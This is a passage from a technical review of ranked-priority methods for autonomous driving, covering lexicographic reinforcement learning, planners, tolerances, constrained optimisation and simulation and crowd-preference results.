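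The result is a weighted sum in which training sets the weights. The program works on all the goals at once but adjusts to the higher ones faster, so the limits they place on each lower goal are nearly settled while it is still adjusting to that goal. If the underlying single-goal algorithm reaches a local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve), the ranked version reaches a local optimum of the ranking. Under stronger assumptions, one version reaches a global optimum.

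The method also needs less advance knowledge than constrained reinforcement learning, the most similar method, in which the designer must set a limit before training, such as a maximum collision rate. If the limit is too low, no policy can meet it. If it is too high, training stops pushing the car to reduce collisions once it meets the limit. The ranked method instead learns how safe the car can be and then keeps it close to that level.

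### Projecting each update

The multipliers respond only after a higher goal has got worse. Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *LPPG-RL*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, try to prevent the damage before each update. If the parameters move a small distance α in direction d, goal i changes by approximately α × (gᵢ · d), where gᵢ is the goal's gradient and the dot is the usual product of two vectors. The method therefore looks for the direction closest to the lowest goal's gradient that satisfies

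gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every goal i

In a policy with two parameters, the safety gradient might be (0, 1) and the progress gradient (3, −1). Their dot product is −1, so following the progress gradient would reduce safety. Removing the part of the progress gradient that conflicts with safety leaves (3, 0). This new direction has a dot product of 9 with the progress gradient, compared with 10 for the original direction, and a dot product of 0 with the safety gradient. The car gives up a tenth of the improvement in progress and, to a first approximation, loses no safety.

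That approximation is accurate only for small steps. The paper's convergence theorem caps the step size for each goal at 2(gᵢ · d) / (Lᵢ‖d‖²), where Lᵢ reflects how quickly the goal's gradient changes. In the example, gᵢ · d is zero for safety, so the cap is zero too. Taken literally, the theorem requires a step size of zero whenever the projection has just resolved a conflict. In practice, training takes the step anyway, and safety may get slightly worse.

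The projected update doesn't improve safety either. If the progress gradient were (0, −1), directly opposed to safety, the projected update would be zero and training would stall. Qiu and colleagues deal with this by choosing a random cut-off in the ranking at each update and ignoring every goal below it. When the cut-off falls just after safety, the update follows the safety gradient alone. If the remaining goals still leave no direction to move in, the program drops the lowest one and tries again.

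The random cut-off was essential in tests on a flat map, where the learner had to stay inside the boundary, avoid a rectangular obstacle and reach a goal area, in that order of priority. After a million training steps, the full method averaged 0 on the obstacle rule, meaning no violations, and 427 on reaching the goal. Without the random cut-off, it averaged −12 and 704. The Lagrangian method averaged −20 and 740. Both had learned to reach the goal by going through the obstacle, even though the version without the cut-off projected every update. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the early stage of training, when the program has seen little of the map and its estimated gradients are unreliable.

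After a second goal area was added, reversing the priority of the two areas changed which one the learner favoured. However, the map had no traffic, road layout or pedestrians, so the tests provide little evidence about driving.

The projection takes little computing time when there are few goals. With three or more, removing one conflict can bring back another, so the program goes through the goals repeatedly, using Dykstra's algorithm, until it finds the closest permitted direction. This took 0.93 milliseconds with one goal area, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver. With 20 areas, roughly the number of rules in Chang and colleagues' benchmark, it took 22 milliseconds and the solver took 87. With 100 areas, both took close to three seconds. The projection runs only during training; the finished policy is a single network that produces an action directly.

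### Pr-IQN, a filter for partial rankings

The filters described so far need all priorities ranked in a single order. Abouelazm and colleagues designed their 2026 method, Pr-IQN, for partial rankings. It again chooses from a list of actions, but each action combines a target speed with a target position across the lane instead of specifying a steering angle. A separate planner then turns the chosen pair into a smooth path.

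A neural network first combines the camera image, laser scan, navigation command and the car's own motion into one internal description of the scene. Several output branches, called value heads, share this description. Each goal has its own head, so adding a goal means adding a head.

For every action, each head estimates the distribution of the return, which is the total discounted reward from then on, as a set of quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. The program subtracts the average of each goal's quantiles and divides by their standard deviation, so that goals measured in different units can be compared.

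The program then compares the actions on one goal at a time, using a measure called quantile dominance. It builds an ideal profile by taking the best value that any action achieves at each quantile. An action's score is its average distance from this profile, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

score(a) = −average over quantiles of |Z(a) − Z*|

where Z(a) is the action's rescaled return at a quantile and Z* is the ideal. If two scores differ by more than the goal's tolerance, the action with the higher score dominates. Otherwise the two actions tie on that goal.

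Abouelazm and colleagues' formulas compare only the actions' average rescaled returns, although they present this as a comparison of whole distributions. No action can exceed the ideal profile, so an action's average distance from it equals the ideal's average minus the action's average. When the program subtracts one score from another, the ideal's average cancels out, leaving the difference between the two actions' averages. Suppose stopping has a rescaled safety return of 0 at each of three quantiles, while creeping has −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Both average 0, so they tie, even though creeping is much worse in the bad case. A designer who wants rare disasters to count for more would have to add that separately.

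Rescaling can also make a tolerance behave oddly if the program computes the standard deviation over the actions available at that moment, because one very dangerous option then shrinks the rescaled differences between the others. The safety values from the junction were −0.10 for stopping, −0.15 for creeping and −2.0 for going. If these values are treated as certain, their standard deviation is about 0.88. The rescaled gap between stopping and creeping is then only about 0.06, which counts as a tie at a tolerance of 0.2, one of the two settings in the paper. If going had a safety value of −0.20 instead, the standard deviation would be about 0.04 and the rescaled gap would be about 1.2, so stopping would dominate creeping even though neither action's safety value had changed.

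After comparing the actions on the top goal, the program moves down the ranking, handling each goal only after all those above it. It keeps all results from the higher goals and compares only the pairs of actions that are still tied. If two actions are incomparable, neither eliminates the other. At least one action survives at each goal. The car then picks at random from the actions that survive at the lowest goal, or from a combined set if several goals share the lowest place.

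The program also uses the surviving sets in training. When it updates the estimate for a goal, it assumes that in the next situation the car will take the surviving action with the best average return on that goal. This restriction, which works like the restricted maximum in lexicographic Q-learning, keeps gains from dangerous shortcuts out of the progress head's estimates. In simulations by Abouelazm and colleagues, cars using this method collided less often than cars using a similar network trained on a weighted sum, but they offer no proof that the training converges.

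### Planning without learning

A planner needs no training. It predicts how the car and other road users will move over the next few seconds, calculates the violation scores of possible paths, and searches for the path that ranks first. The search is difficult because there are infinitely many paths and standard optimisation programs are designed to minimise a single number.

The most common approach handles the rules one at a time, from highest priority to lowest. The program minimises violation of the top rule, adds a constraint that this violation must not increase, then minimises violation of the second rule, and so on down the list. With 19 rules, that can mean 19 optimisations for every plan.

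*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness. Each stage ignores the goals below it, so the search may settle on a solution that is unnecessarily bad for them. Suppose an obstacle has room on both sides, and the collision rule alone leads the search to a path on the left, over the centre line. A path on the right would score better at the next stage, but a search that improves the path in small steps would have to move it through the obstacle, which the constraint forbids. The car ends up over the line even though a path on the right was just as safe.

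Lexicographic descent avoids this by considering all the rules from the start. It minimises a weighted sum, and during the search it shrinks each lower rule's weight towards zero relative to the weight of the rule above it. For three rules, weights of 1, 1/k and 1/k² do this as k grows.

The obstacle scene from the start of the report shows the effect when collision ranks first, crossing the line second and delay third. Crossing the line, for example, scores 2/k for the two seconds spent over it and 3/k² for the three seconds of delay.

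| k | Clip the obstacle | Cross the line | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 29 | 5 | 0.0725 | 0.0713 |

At k = 10 the sum puts crossing the line ahead of waiting, but from k = 29 onwards it puts waiting first, as the ranking does. For any two paths, the sum gives the same order as the ranking once k is large enough, but, as with other fixed weights, no single k is generally large enough for all pairs.

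Penlington and colleagues begin with a small k, take a few steps towards a better path, raise k, and repeat. In the example with room on both sides, the centre-line rule could then shift the path to the right before the collision rule outweighs it. If k were huge from the start, the top rule would outweigh the others immediately, which would bring back the weakness of solving in sequence, and the enormous differences between the weights would make the calculation unstable.

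Penlington and colleagues guarantee only that the search approaches a set of paths where no small permitted change would reduce the top rule's violation, which solving in sequence also guarantees. They don't guarantee the best such path, or anything comparable for the lower rules. If the lower rules' weights shrink too quickly, those rules stop influencing the search. They report that the method beat solving in sequence in a driving case study, but leave open which kinds of problem allow it to find the true optimum.

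The proof also requires each rule's score to change smoothly. Scores for speed limits, lane keeping and stopping at red lights can do this. The score for avoiding collisions with several objects usually doesn't, because it depends on the nearest object, and which object is nearest can change suddenly. The designer then has to replace the collision rule, which is first in most rankings, with a smooth approximation.

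### Packing the ranking into one number

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) also turns the ranking into a single number, but rounds the violation scores first. Minimum-violation planning is for situations where the car can't satisfy every rule. It aims to break the less important ones as little as possible. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating requirements over time, with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

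Each formula produces a number called its robustness, which is positive if the car complies with room to spare and negative if it violates the formula. In the standard version, the robustness of "always stay at or below 45 km/h" is the smallest value of 45 minus the car's speed during the trip, so a car that peaks at 50 km/h has a robustness of −5. "Eventually return to the lane" uses the largest value instead of the smallest, so the car can leave its lane temporarily, for example to pass a broken-down vehicle. In Halder and colleagues' illustration of this case, the best path passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, two others pass it but never return, and the worst causes a collision.

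If each violation has a limited number of levels, a computer can combine them all into one whole number. With three rules and eight levels each, from 0 to 7, each level fits into three binary digits, and the program puts the most important rule's digits on the left. A path with levels 0, 1 and 7 gets 000 001 111, which is 15 in decimal. Levels of 0, 2 and 1 give 000 010 001, or 17, and levels of 1, 0 and 0 give 001 000 000, or 64. The path with the smallest number is the best one under the ranking.

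This is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of 64, 8 and 1. The sum preserves the ranking because rounding fixes both the largest possible violation and the smallest difference that counts. Halder and colleagues space the levels unevenly, which allows finer distinctions in some ranges than in others. The size of a standard 64-bit number limits precision. Nineteen rules with eight levels each need 57 bits, but with sixteen levels each they would need 76.

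The planner then needs only one optimisation, whatever the number of rules. The packed number jumps from one value to the next, so a search that follows a smooth slope would fail. Halder and colleagues therefore adapt a solver that samples many sequences of steering and acceleration. This lets them use any formula in the language, including ones that lexicographic descent would first have to smooth. However, sampling may miss the best path.

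### Cost, guarantees and advance knowledge

| Method | Computing cost | What theory guarantees | What designers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic Q-learning | Long training, then a quick filter | The ranked optimum, in small problems that meet all five conditions | A list of actions and a tolerance |
| Lagrangian policy gradient | Long training, then one network | A local optimum, or a global one under stronger assumptions | Separate learning speeds for the goals |
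| LPPG-RL | Long training with a projection at each update | A local or global optimum, if steps stay under the cap | A fixed order |
| Pr-IQN | Long training, then comparisons between pairs of actions | At least one surviving action | A list of actions and a tolerance for each goal |
| Solving in sequence | Up to one optimisation per rule for each plan | No small change improves the top rule | A model of how traffic moves |
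| Lexicographic descent | One search with changing weights for each plan | The same as solving in sequence | A traffic model, smooth rules and a schedule for the weights |
| Packed violation scores | One search for each plan | The correct order among rounded scores | A traffic model, logical formulas and rounding levels |

No method in the table guarantees that a car on a real road will follow the ranking. The strongest theorem, for lexicographic Q-learning, applies to problems far smaller than driving. The planners' guarantees depend on the accuracy of their predictions, so a path with a collision score of zero may still end in a crash if another driver does something the model didn't predict.

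The methods also differ in how easily someone could change the order after the car is built. In lexicographic Q-learning, the order affects the stored Q-values as well as the final choice. The progress estimate of 3.85 in the earlier example is correct only if the safety filter removes the action "go" at the junction. If someone moved progress to the top, that estimate would be wrong, and the car would need more training. Qiu and colleagues likewise list the fixed order as a limitation of their method and leave changing priorities to future work.

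Abouelazm and colleagues tested a possible way around this, a version of Pr-IQN that ignores the order during training and applies it only when choosing an action. With a full ranking, it drove nearly as well as the normal version, but with a partial ranking it drove clearly worse. They didn't test changing the order between trips.

A planner can adopt a new order the next time it calculates a path. To change the order, the designer reassigns the shrinking weights in lexicographic descent, or moves one rule's digits to the left of another's in packed scores. The software could offer that control to a passenger as easily as to an engineer. Letting passengers edit the formulas themselves would be harder, since Halder and colleagues mention user studies that question how well people understand signal temporal logic. Moving the collision rule down the list would be as easy as swapping comfort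 and progress, unless the manufacturer locks the collision rule's position.

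## Where does strict ranking fail, and do tolerances repair it?

Suppose a car is waiting at a side road to join busy traffic, and collision risk ranks above delay. If it waits for the traffic to thin, its collision risk is 1.0 in a million and the delay is 300 seconds. If it takes the next gap, the risk is 1.1 in a million and the delay is 5 seconds. Waiting has the lower risk, so under a strict ranking the car waits.

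Going instead of waiting adds a one-in-ten-million risk of collision. Over ten million such junctions, waiting would prevent one collision on average and add about 93 years of delay.

If the traffic hasn't thinned after five minutes, the car may make the same comparison and wait again. Planners that look only a few seconds ahead are especially prone to this, because standing still for a few seconds is usually safer than moving, and the plan leaves out the risk of going later. A learned Q-value includes later risks but discounts them. With a discount factor of 0.99, postponing a risky move by one step makes its risk count 1% less. Waiting one more step then scores better whenever the risk of waiting that step is below 1% of the risk of going.

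One experiment in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* may show this kind of paralysis. A learner had to reach a goal on a grid without entering unsafe squares, with a 10% chance at each step of being pushed in a random direction. The neural-network version of ranked Q-learning was the safest method tested, but it earned no reward for reaching the goal. The paper doesn't explain why, but the random pushes mean that any route near an unsafe square carries some risk. Two policy-gradient versions of the ranking were less safe and earned the most reward, so a ranking doesn't always lead to this result.

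### Why exact ties disappear

In the obstacle scene at the start of the report, crossing the line and waiting tied at exactly zero collision energy only because the table treated the outcomes as certain. A real car works with estimated risks, which vary continuously, so two estimates will almost never be equal. The lane-centring distances in Chang and colleagues' benchmark have the same problem, but collision risk is ranked first, so even a tiny difference in it overrides every other goal.

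The differences that break ties may not be real. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that learned value estimates are noisy and fluctuate during training, so a car under strict priorities may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, or even stand still. At the side road, a simulator would have to run each option about 840 million times before a difference of 0.1 in a million reached two standard errors.

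A tolerance can absorb errors in the estimates, in which case it should shrink as the estimates improve. It can also stop a small but real difference in risk from outweighing a long delay, in which case it has to stay. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the tolerance to zero very slowly, because if it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, leftover errors will break ties. This handles estimation errors, but it doesn't help the car at the side road, which would wait even with exact estimates of both risks.

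Too large a tolerance can lead to more collisions. When Abouelazm and colleagues tested Pr-IQN with a full ranking in their densest traffic, the car collided in 51% of episodes at a tolerance of 0.4 and in 35% at 0.2. They didn't test smaller values, so their results don't show how low the tolerance can go before the car starts to freeze.

### Three options and one tolerance

With a tolerance of 0.2 in a million, the two risks at the side road tie, and the car goes because that is quicker. This works for two options but can fail with three. Suppose the car has a slow, a medium and a fast way to complete a manoeuvre. The table gives each risk as a multiple of the tolerance, so two risks tie if they differ by 1 or less.

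| Option | Risk (in tolerances) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 60 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 30 |
| Fast | 1.6 | 5 |

Medium beats slow, because their risks tie and medium has less delay. Fast beats medium for the same reason. But slow beats fast, because the gap of 1.6 between their risks exceeds the tolerance. Every option loses to one of the others, so none is best.

A planner that goes through the options one by one and keeps the winner so far will still produce an answer, but which one depends on the order. It ends with fast if it considers slow, then medium, then fast, with medium if the order is fast, slow, medium, and with slow if the order is medium, fast, slow.

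The filter in lexicographic Q-learning avoids the cycle by comparing every option with the safest one available. Slow has the lowest risk, so the cut-off is 1. Slow and medium pass, and the car picks medium because it has less delay. If a parked van makes the slow option impossible, medium becomes the safest option, the cut-off rises to 1.8, and the car picks fast. Removing an option the car would not have chosen therefore doubles the risk it accepts.

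This is menu dependence, meaning that the choice between two options depends on what else is available. It is a particular problem for planners that sample possible paths at random. Such a planner might accept the fast path only because its sample left out the slow one.

Pr-IQN also compares actions in pairs, but it avoids the cycle because it eliminates the fast action when it compares risks. The fast action's shorter delay can then no longer eliminate the medium one. Apart from the effects of rescaling, Pr-IQN with a full ranking makes the same choice as the filter, including the switch to the fast action when the slow one is unavailable.

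Rounding removes both the cycle and the menu dependence. If the car rounds each risk down to a whole number of tolerances, slow and medium are always at level 0 and fast is always at level 1, so the car picks medium with or without the slow option. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* mentions storing Q-values at low precision as one way to implement a tolerance, and Halder and colleagues' packed scores also rely on rounding.

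However, rounding creates arbitrary boundaries. Risks of 0.99 and 1.01 fall on different levels, so the car would accept a five-minute delay to reduce risk by 0.02 but ignore the difference between 0 and 0.99. The three-option example shows that no rule can treat every gap up to the tolerance as a tie, let every larger gap decide, and still rank slow, medium and fast consistently.

### How small losses add up

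The tolerance applies again at every decision, so a car can give up a little safety each time. If each decision costs at most τ on the top goal and the discount factor is γ, the total loss is at most

τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ / (1 − γ)

This explains the limit quoted earlier from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss can reach 1.0, a hundred times the tolerance. If the reward function subtracts 1 for a collision, a loss of 1.0 is as bad as a certain, immediate crash.

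The paper shows that the loss can get this large with an example that has one situation and two actions. The careful action earns 0.01 on the top goal each time, and the quick action earns nothing. The careful action's Q-value for that goal is 1.00, made up of 0.01 now and 0.99 from being careful at every later step. The quick action's Q-value is 0.99, because the calculation also assumes that the car will be careful from the next step on. The gap is within the tolerance, so the quick action passes the filter and is chosen for doing better on a lower goal. The same thing happens at every later step, so the car earns 0 on the top goal instead of 1.00.

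The bound requires only the first four of the five convergence conditions (a finite problem, limited rewards, discounting and endless exploration), so the tolerance can be any size. If the program uses separate tolerances for updating Q-values and choosing actions, the one for updating must eventually be no larger than the one for choosing actions.

Even after long training, the bound doesn't guarantee that the policy will converge, so the car could keep switching between actions. The bound also covers only the top two goals. A larger tolerance may admit an action that is slightly worse for the top goal and best for the second, but nothing limits how badly that action scores on the third.

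Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) use the same formula in reverse in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.) The designer first chooses the acceptable total loss δ on a goal, then sets the tolerance for each decision to (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. To keep the total loss within 0.01, the tolerance has to be 0.0001 when γ is 0.99 and 0.00001 when γ is 0.999.

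This limits the accumulated loss, but such a small tolerance may be smaller than the errors in a neural network's estimates, and it may be too small to get a waiting car moving. Wray and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice, which is reasonable if few decisions use up the whole tolerance. A designer who relaxes it needs other evidence that the losses stay small.

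### Can one number replace the ranking?

A designer who responds to these problems by returning to a single score can't preserve a strict ranking of continuous scores, even with a very large weight on collisions. A classical result rules this out for any formula. Suppose a single number could represent a ranking of risk above delay. At each level of risk, the number for no delay would have to be higher than the number for an hour's delay, so each level would take up its own interval on the number line. These intervals couldn't overlap, because lower risk always wins, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But a continuous scale has more levels of risk than there are fractions, because a one-by-one list can include every fraction but not every point on a continuous scale.

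With finitely many known options, a large enough weight still works, as it did in the obstacle scene. At the side road, a car using a weighted sum waits if a collision counts for more than 2.95 billion seconds of delay, the same 93 years as before. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single-number reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

A fixed score cannot always reproduce the choices of the filter with a tolerance, even with only three options. The filter picks medium over fast when slow is available, but fast over medium when slow is unavailable. To match both choices, a fixed score would have to rank medium both above and below fast, which is impossible with any weights.

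Shakerinava and colleagues also prove when a single number is insufficient. They build on Hausner's 1954 theorem, which keeps the usual axioms of expected utility except continuity. Lists of numbers compared in order can always represent such preferences, but the theorem doesn't determine how long the lists must be. Shakerinava and colleagues add an assumption called Safety First, under which one outcome, such as a fatal crash, is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it.

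If preferences among the safe outcomes still satisfy continuity, two numbers are enough to score each outcome. The crash scores (−1, 0), and a safe outcome scores (0, u), where u measures everything else. The average of the first number over the possible outcomes is minus the probability of a crash. If the collisions at the side road are crashes of this kind, that average is −0.0000010 for waiting and −0.0000011 for going, so waiting ranks higher.

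This result follows from the preferences themselves, so a better learning algorithm won't change it. Anyone who accepts Safety First and the other axioms has to wait. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that ranked objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

### Setting a limit on risk

Constrained optimisation sets a limit on risk and minimises delay among the options that meet it. With a limit of 1.2 in a million, the car at the side road goes. In the three-option example, with a limit of one tolerance, the car chooses medium whether or not slow is available, as long as it must pick a single option. Whether an option is acceptable depends only on its own risk, so there is no cycle and no menu dependence.

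The limit is as hard to choose here as in constrained reinforcement learning. With this limit, the car would accept a risk of 1.19 in a million instead of 0.1 in a million to save one second.

Constraints can also make the best policy random. Suppose the limit on average risk is 1.05 in a million. Waiting every time meets the limit and going every time exceeds it, but going at random half the time meets it exactly and cuts the average delay from 300 seconds to 152.5. Two identical cars at the same junction could then act differently because of a random choice, which would be awkward to explain after a crash.

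The best policy may also depend on where the car starts. If the limit covers a whole trip, a car that starts near the side road may have enough of its risk allowance left to go. A car that has already driven through a dangerous roundabout may have to wait at the same side road.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a strict ranking avoids both complications. With discounting and finitely many situations and actions, some policy takes a single action in each situation and is best from every starting point. They trace the difference to the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third possibility, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Constraints violate both independence and continuity, while a strict ranking violates only continuity. The proof doesn't cover rankings with tolerances, so a designer who adds a tolerance to get the car moving can't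 rely on the result.

They also compare the methods on a route where the shortest path crosses an unsafe area. The ranking produces a path around the area, while a penalty or a limit that allows some risk can produce a path through it. A limit of zero risk gives the same path as the ranking, but only because a completely safe path exists. In traffic, where no path is completely safe, a limit of zero would rule out every option.

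Designers can combine ranks and limits. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) arranges the goals in a graph and gives each link its own slack, the amount of a higher-priority goal that the car may give up to improve a lower one. A chain of goals gives a ranking with tolerances, and a fan-shaped graph gives a constrained optimization problem. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports further shortcomings in ranked learning with thresholds and proposes fixes that help in many cases.

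### Orders that depend on the situation

Another option is to let the order change. Wray and colleagues plan routes for a car that can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. Their planner has two goals, saving time and sparing a tired driver from driving. While the driver is attentive, saving time ranks first, with ten seconds of slack that lets the planner favour roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, sparing the driver ranks first, with no slack. On a map of central Boston, the planner chose a direct route for an attentive driver and a longer, self-driving one for a tired driver.

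Fixed weights cannot reproduce some conditional orders, even in a small problem. Wray and colleagues prove this with four situations. Getting the right action in two of them requires weights of exactly 1/3 and 2/3, with ties broken the right way, while the other two require the reverse weights. Planning with ranked priorities took modestly longer than with a weighted sum, at 16,219 seconds compared with 14,522 on the largest map, New York.

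Changing the order wouldn't safely solve the problem at the side road, though. If delay moved above risk after two minutes of waiting, a strict ranking would accept any risk to save one more second. It would be safer to keep risk on top and widen the tolerance after a long wait, up to a fixed limit on risk.

Conditional orders can also conflict. Suppose the order for side streets puts time first and sends the car to the main road, while the order for main roads puts quiet first and sends it back. Each order works as intended, but the car goes round in circles. Wray and colleagues can guarantee that their planning method settles on an answer only by assuming that the group of situations with the largest remaining error settles first and then stays fixed. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) instead computes a separate policy for each context, then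 combines them into one policy without such loops. The method must be given the order for each context or infer it from expert data, and the paper acknowledges that this choice raises ethical as well as technical questions.

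## Does a ranking make simulated driving safer, and does it match human judgement?

The most direct test of a ranking against a weighted sum is the 2026 study by Abouelazm and colleagues. They trained simulated cars in CARLA to cross intersections without signals. The training scenes had random obstacles and traffic around several T-junctions and four-way intersections. The tests used one T-junction and two four-way intersections that were not used in training. They trained each version of the software from three random starting points, called seeds, and ran every trained car through the tests three times.

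The table gives the percentage of test episodes that ended in success and in a collision. Light, medium and dense mean 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum traffic. Unless labelled otherwise, the ranked versions are Pr-IQN with a full ranking that also applied during training.

| Version | Success: light / medium / dense | Collision: light / medium / dense |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 / 51.3 / 43.4 | 24.8 / 47.2 / 53.8 |
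| Weighted sum, larger network | 70.4 / 53.2 / 49.8 | 27.2 / 45.1 / 48.5 |
| Separate estimate per goal, averaged | 59.4 / 37.4 / 39.1 | 40.3 / 61.7 / 60.4 |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3 / 58.0 / 45.5 | 21.7 / 40.3 / 51.2 |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6 / 67.9 / 63.7 | 17.5 / 31.4 / 35.3 |
| Same, order ignored in training | 81.6 / 64.6 / 61.2 | 13.6 / 27.7 / 33.5 |
| Partial ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 79.7 / 63.0 / 64.2 | 16.1 / 33.7 / 34.3 |
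| Same, order ignored in training | 69.2 / 51.4 / 50.3 | 25.0 / 44.0 / 45.3 |
| Ranking by mean and variance, tolerance 0.4 | 63.5 / 40.0 / 36.5 | 33.3 / 57.0 / 61.6 |
| Ranking by worst outcomes, tolerance 0.4 | 51.8 / 27.5 / 22.4 | 44.8 / 69.2 / 73.8 |

The researchers' preferred version, the full ranking with a tolerance of 0.2, had 29% to 34% fewer collisions than the weighted sum. It also made more progress, covering an average of 69% of its route in dense traffic compared with 56% for the weighted sum, presumably because a collision ends the trip.

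With only three seeds, one bad training run could account for much of the gap, because the weighted-sum cars varied a lot. Their success rate in dense traffic had a standard deviation of 17.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the ranked cars. The researchers also tried only one scheme for setting the weights, the one from their 2025 paper. The ranking beat that weighted sum, but a better-tuned one might have come closer.

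### Where the improvement came from

Most of the improvement depends on the tolerance. At 0.4, the ranked car did only slightly better than the weighted sum in dense traffic, and worse than the weighted sum with a larger network. The researchers chose 0.2 after seeing results from the same test intersections, so the final figures may be slightly too favourable.

Keeping a separate estimate for each goal isn't enough to reduce collisions. The version that averaged its estimates collided more often than the ordinary weighted sum at every density. But averaging weights comfort as heavily as safety, which may have caused the extra collisions.

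Two more versions kept the ranking but changed how the car compared actions on each goal. One used the mean and variance of the predicted returns. The other used conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. It had the most collisions of any version, at 73.8% in dense traffic, even though a focus on the worst outcomes should suit a car that must avoid rare disasters. Both versions did worse than the weighted sum, so a ranking can make driving more dangerous if the car compares actions badly.

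Abouelazm and colleagues attribute these failures to reducing a whole distribution of returns to one statistic. That explanation is doubtful, because their own measure reduces to a comparison of averages, as shown above for Pr-IQN. The failures may instead occur because estimates of the worst outcomes are noisier than estimates of averages. A tolerance of 0.4 may also suit one measure and not another, and they tested the two alternatives only at that setting.

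The effect of using the order during training is also less clear than the paper suggests. At a tolerance of 0.2, using the order raised success by 3.3 percentage points in medium traffic and 2.5 in dense traffic, but collisions were higher at every density. When the car ignored the order in training, about 4% of its trips in medium and dense traffic ended without the car succeeding, colliding or leaving the road, presumably because it ran out of time. Almost no trips ended this way when it used the order in training, which helps to explain why both successes and collisions rose in medium and dense traffic.

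The study's top-ranked goal is to avoid collisions and stay on the road. The combined failure rates for the two are 18.5%, 31.9% and 36.0% for the preferred version and 15.8%, 30.9% and 34.8% for the version that ignored the order in training. The researchers chose the version that succeeded more often, although their ranking puts safety first. The differences in failure rates are small compared with the variation between runs, so the two versions may be equally safe.

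A car trained with the partial ranking, which did not rank risk and lane keeping against each other, did about as well as one trained with the full ranking. Designers disagree about how to order a similar pair, but the order seems to have mattered little in these scenes.

None of these cars is close to ready for real roads. The preferred version completed 4.7 crossings per collision in light traffic and 1.8 in dense traffic. One of the lenient rewards for crossing intersections in Knox and colleagues' audit scored driving above staying parked only when the car completed more than about five crossings per crash. The preferred version fell below that threshold at every traffic density. The version that used the full ranking but ignored its order in training exceeded the threshold only in light traffic, with 6.0 crossings per collision.

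### Driving through recorded traffic

A planner from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, did much better in simulation on 150 scenes that Waymo had recorded in real traffic (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*). The planner sorts its rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), gives each tier a far larger weight than the one below, and minimises the weighted total ten times a second. This only approximates a strict ranking, because a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss of safety.

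The researchers compared the tiered version with a replay of the human driver in each recording. Across 16 rules on safety and regulation, its average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower than the human's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 points lower to 0.52 higher. With equal weights on all tiers, compliance was 0.91 points below the human's, and with equal but much larger weights, 1.03 points below. They attribute the tiered version's better compliance to the order of the tiers, since stiffer penalties alone didn't help. A benefit from ordering is plausible, but the measured difference is less than one point, and both equal-weight results lie inside the confidence interval for the tiered version.

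The average also gives every rule equal weight, so gains on some rules can hide losses on others that a ranking is supposed to expose. The planner did better than the human at keeping a safe following distance (by 2.6 points) and side clearance (by 1.9), but worse at staying off surfaces where it shouldn't drive (by 2.9), staying in the drivable area (by 2.1) and keeping to the speed limit (by 2.3). The study's rulebook puts both surface rules well above following distance and clearance, so under a strict ranking those gains could not make up for leaving the road.

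Hajieghrary and colleagues also warn against scoring a car by how closely it follows the human's path, because a car that takes a different but equally good lane loses points. Two of their rules did this, and the planner scored about 10 points below the replay of the human's drive, which gets 100% on them by definition. They are right about the scoring, but in the half of the scenes where the planner strayed furthest from the human's path, it also scored 4.8 points below the replay on the three rules about surfaces and speed. In the other half there was no difference. The planner also used the recorded path as a weak guide, which a car on a new trip would not have.

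### Asking people which drive was better

Another way to test an order is to show people two drives through the same scene and ask which they prefer. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) presents a public dataset built for this at Motional, with 92 scenes and 576 simulated drives. Sixty-five people with driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable drive in each pair. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 for each, and the researchers used a statistical model to combine the answers into one preferred drive per pair.

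Experts wrote a rulebook with 14 rules before seeing any of the answers. It left 118 pairs unranked, and a small decision tree trained on the data ranked those. The next table compares this rulebook with the baseline order from Chang and colleagues and with two models fitted to the crowd's choices. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the differences in violation scores, while a random forest combines many decision trees and is much harder to explain.

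| Model | Agreement with the crowd (%) |
|---|---|
| Experts' rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4 ± 2.8 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 ± 2.5 |
| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | 80.9 ± 1.8 |
| Random forest | 82.3 ± 2.4 |

The median person agreed with the combined answers 84.1% of the time, so a score of 81% is respectable. The 84.1% is slightly inflated because each person's own answers helped determine the combined ones. But the fitted weighted sum did about as well as the rankings, so these data provide little evidence that people judge driving by a strict order.

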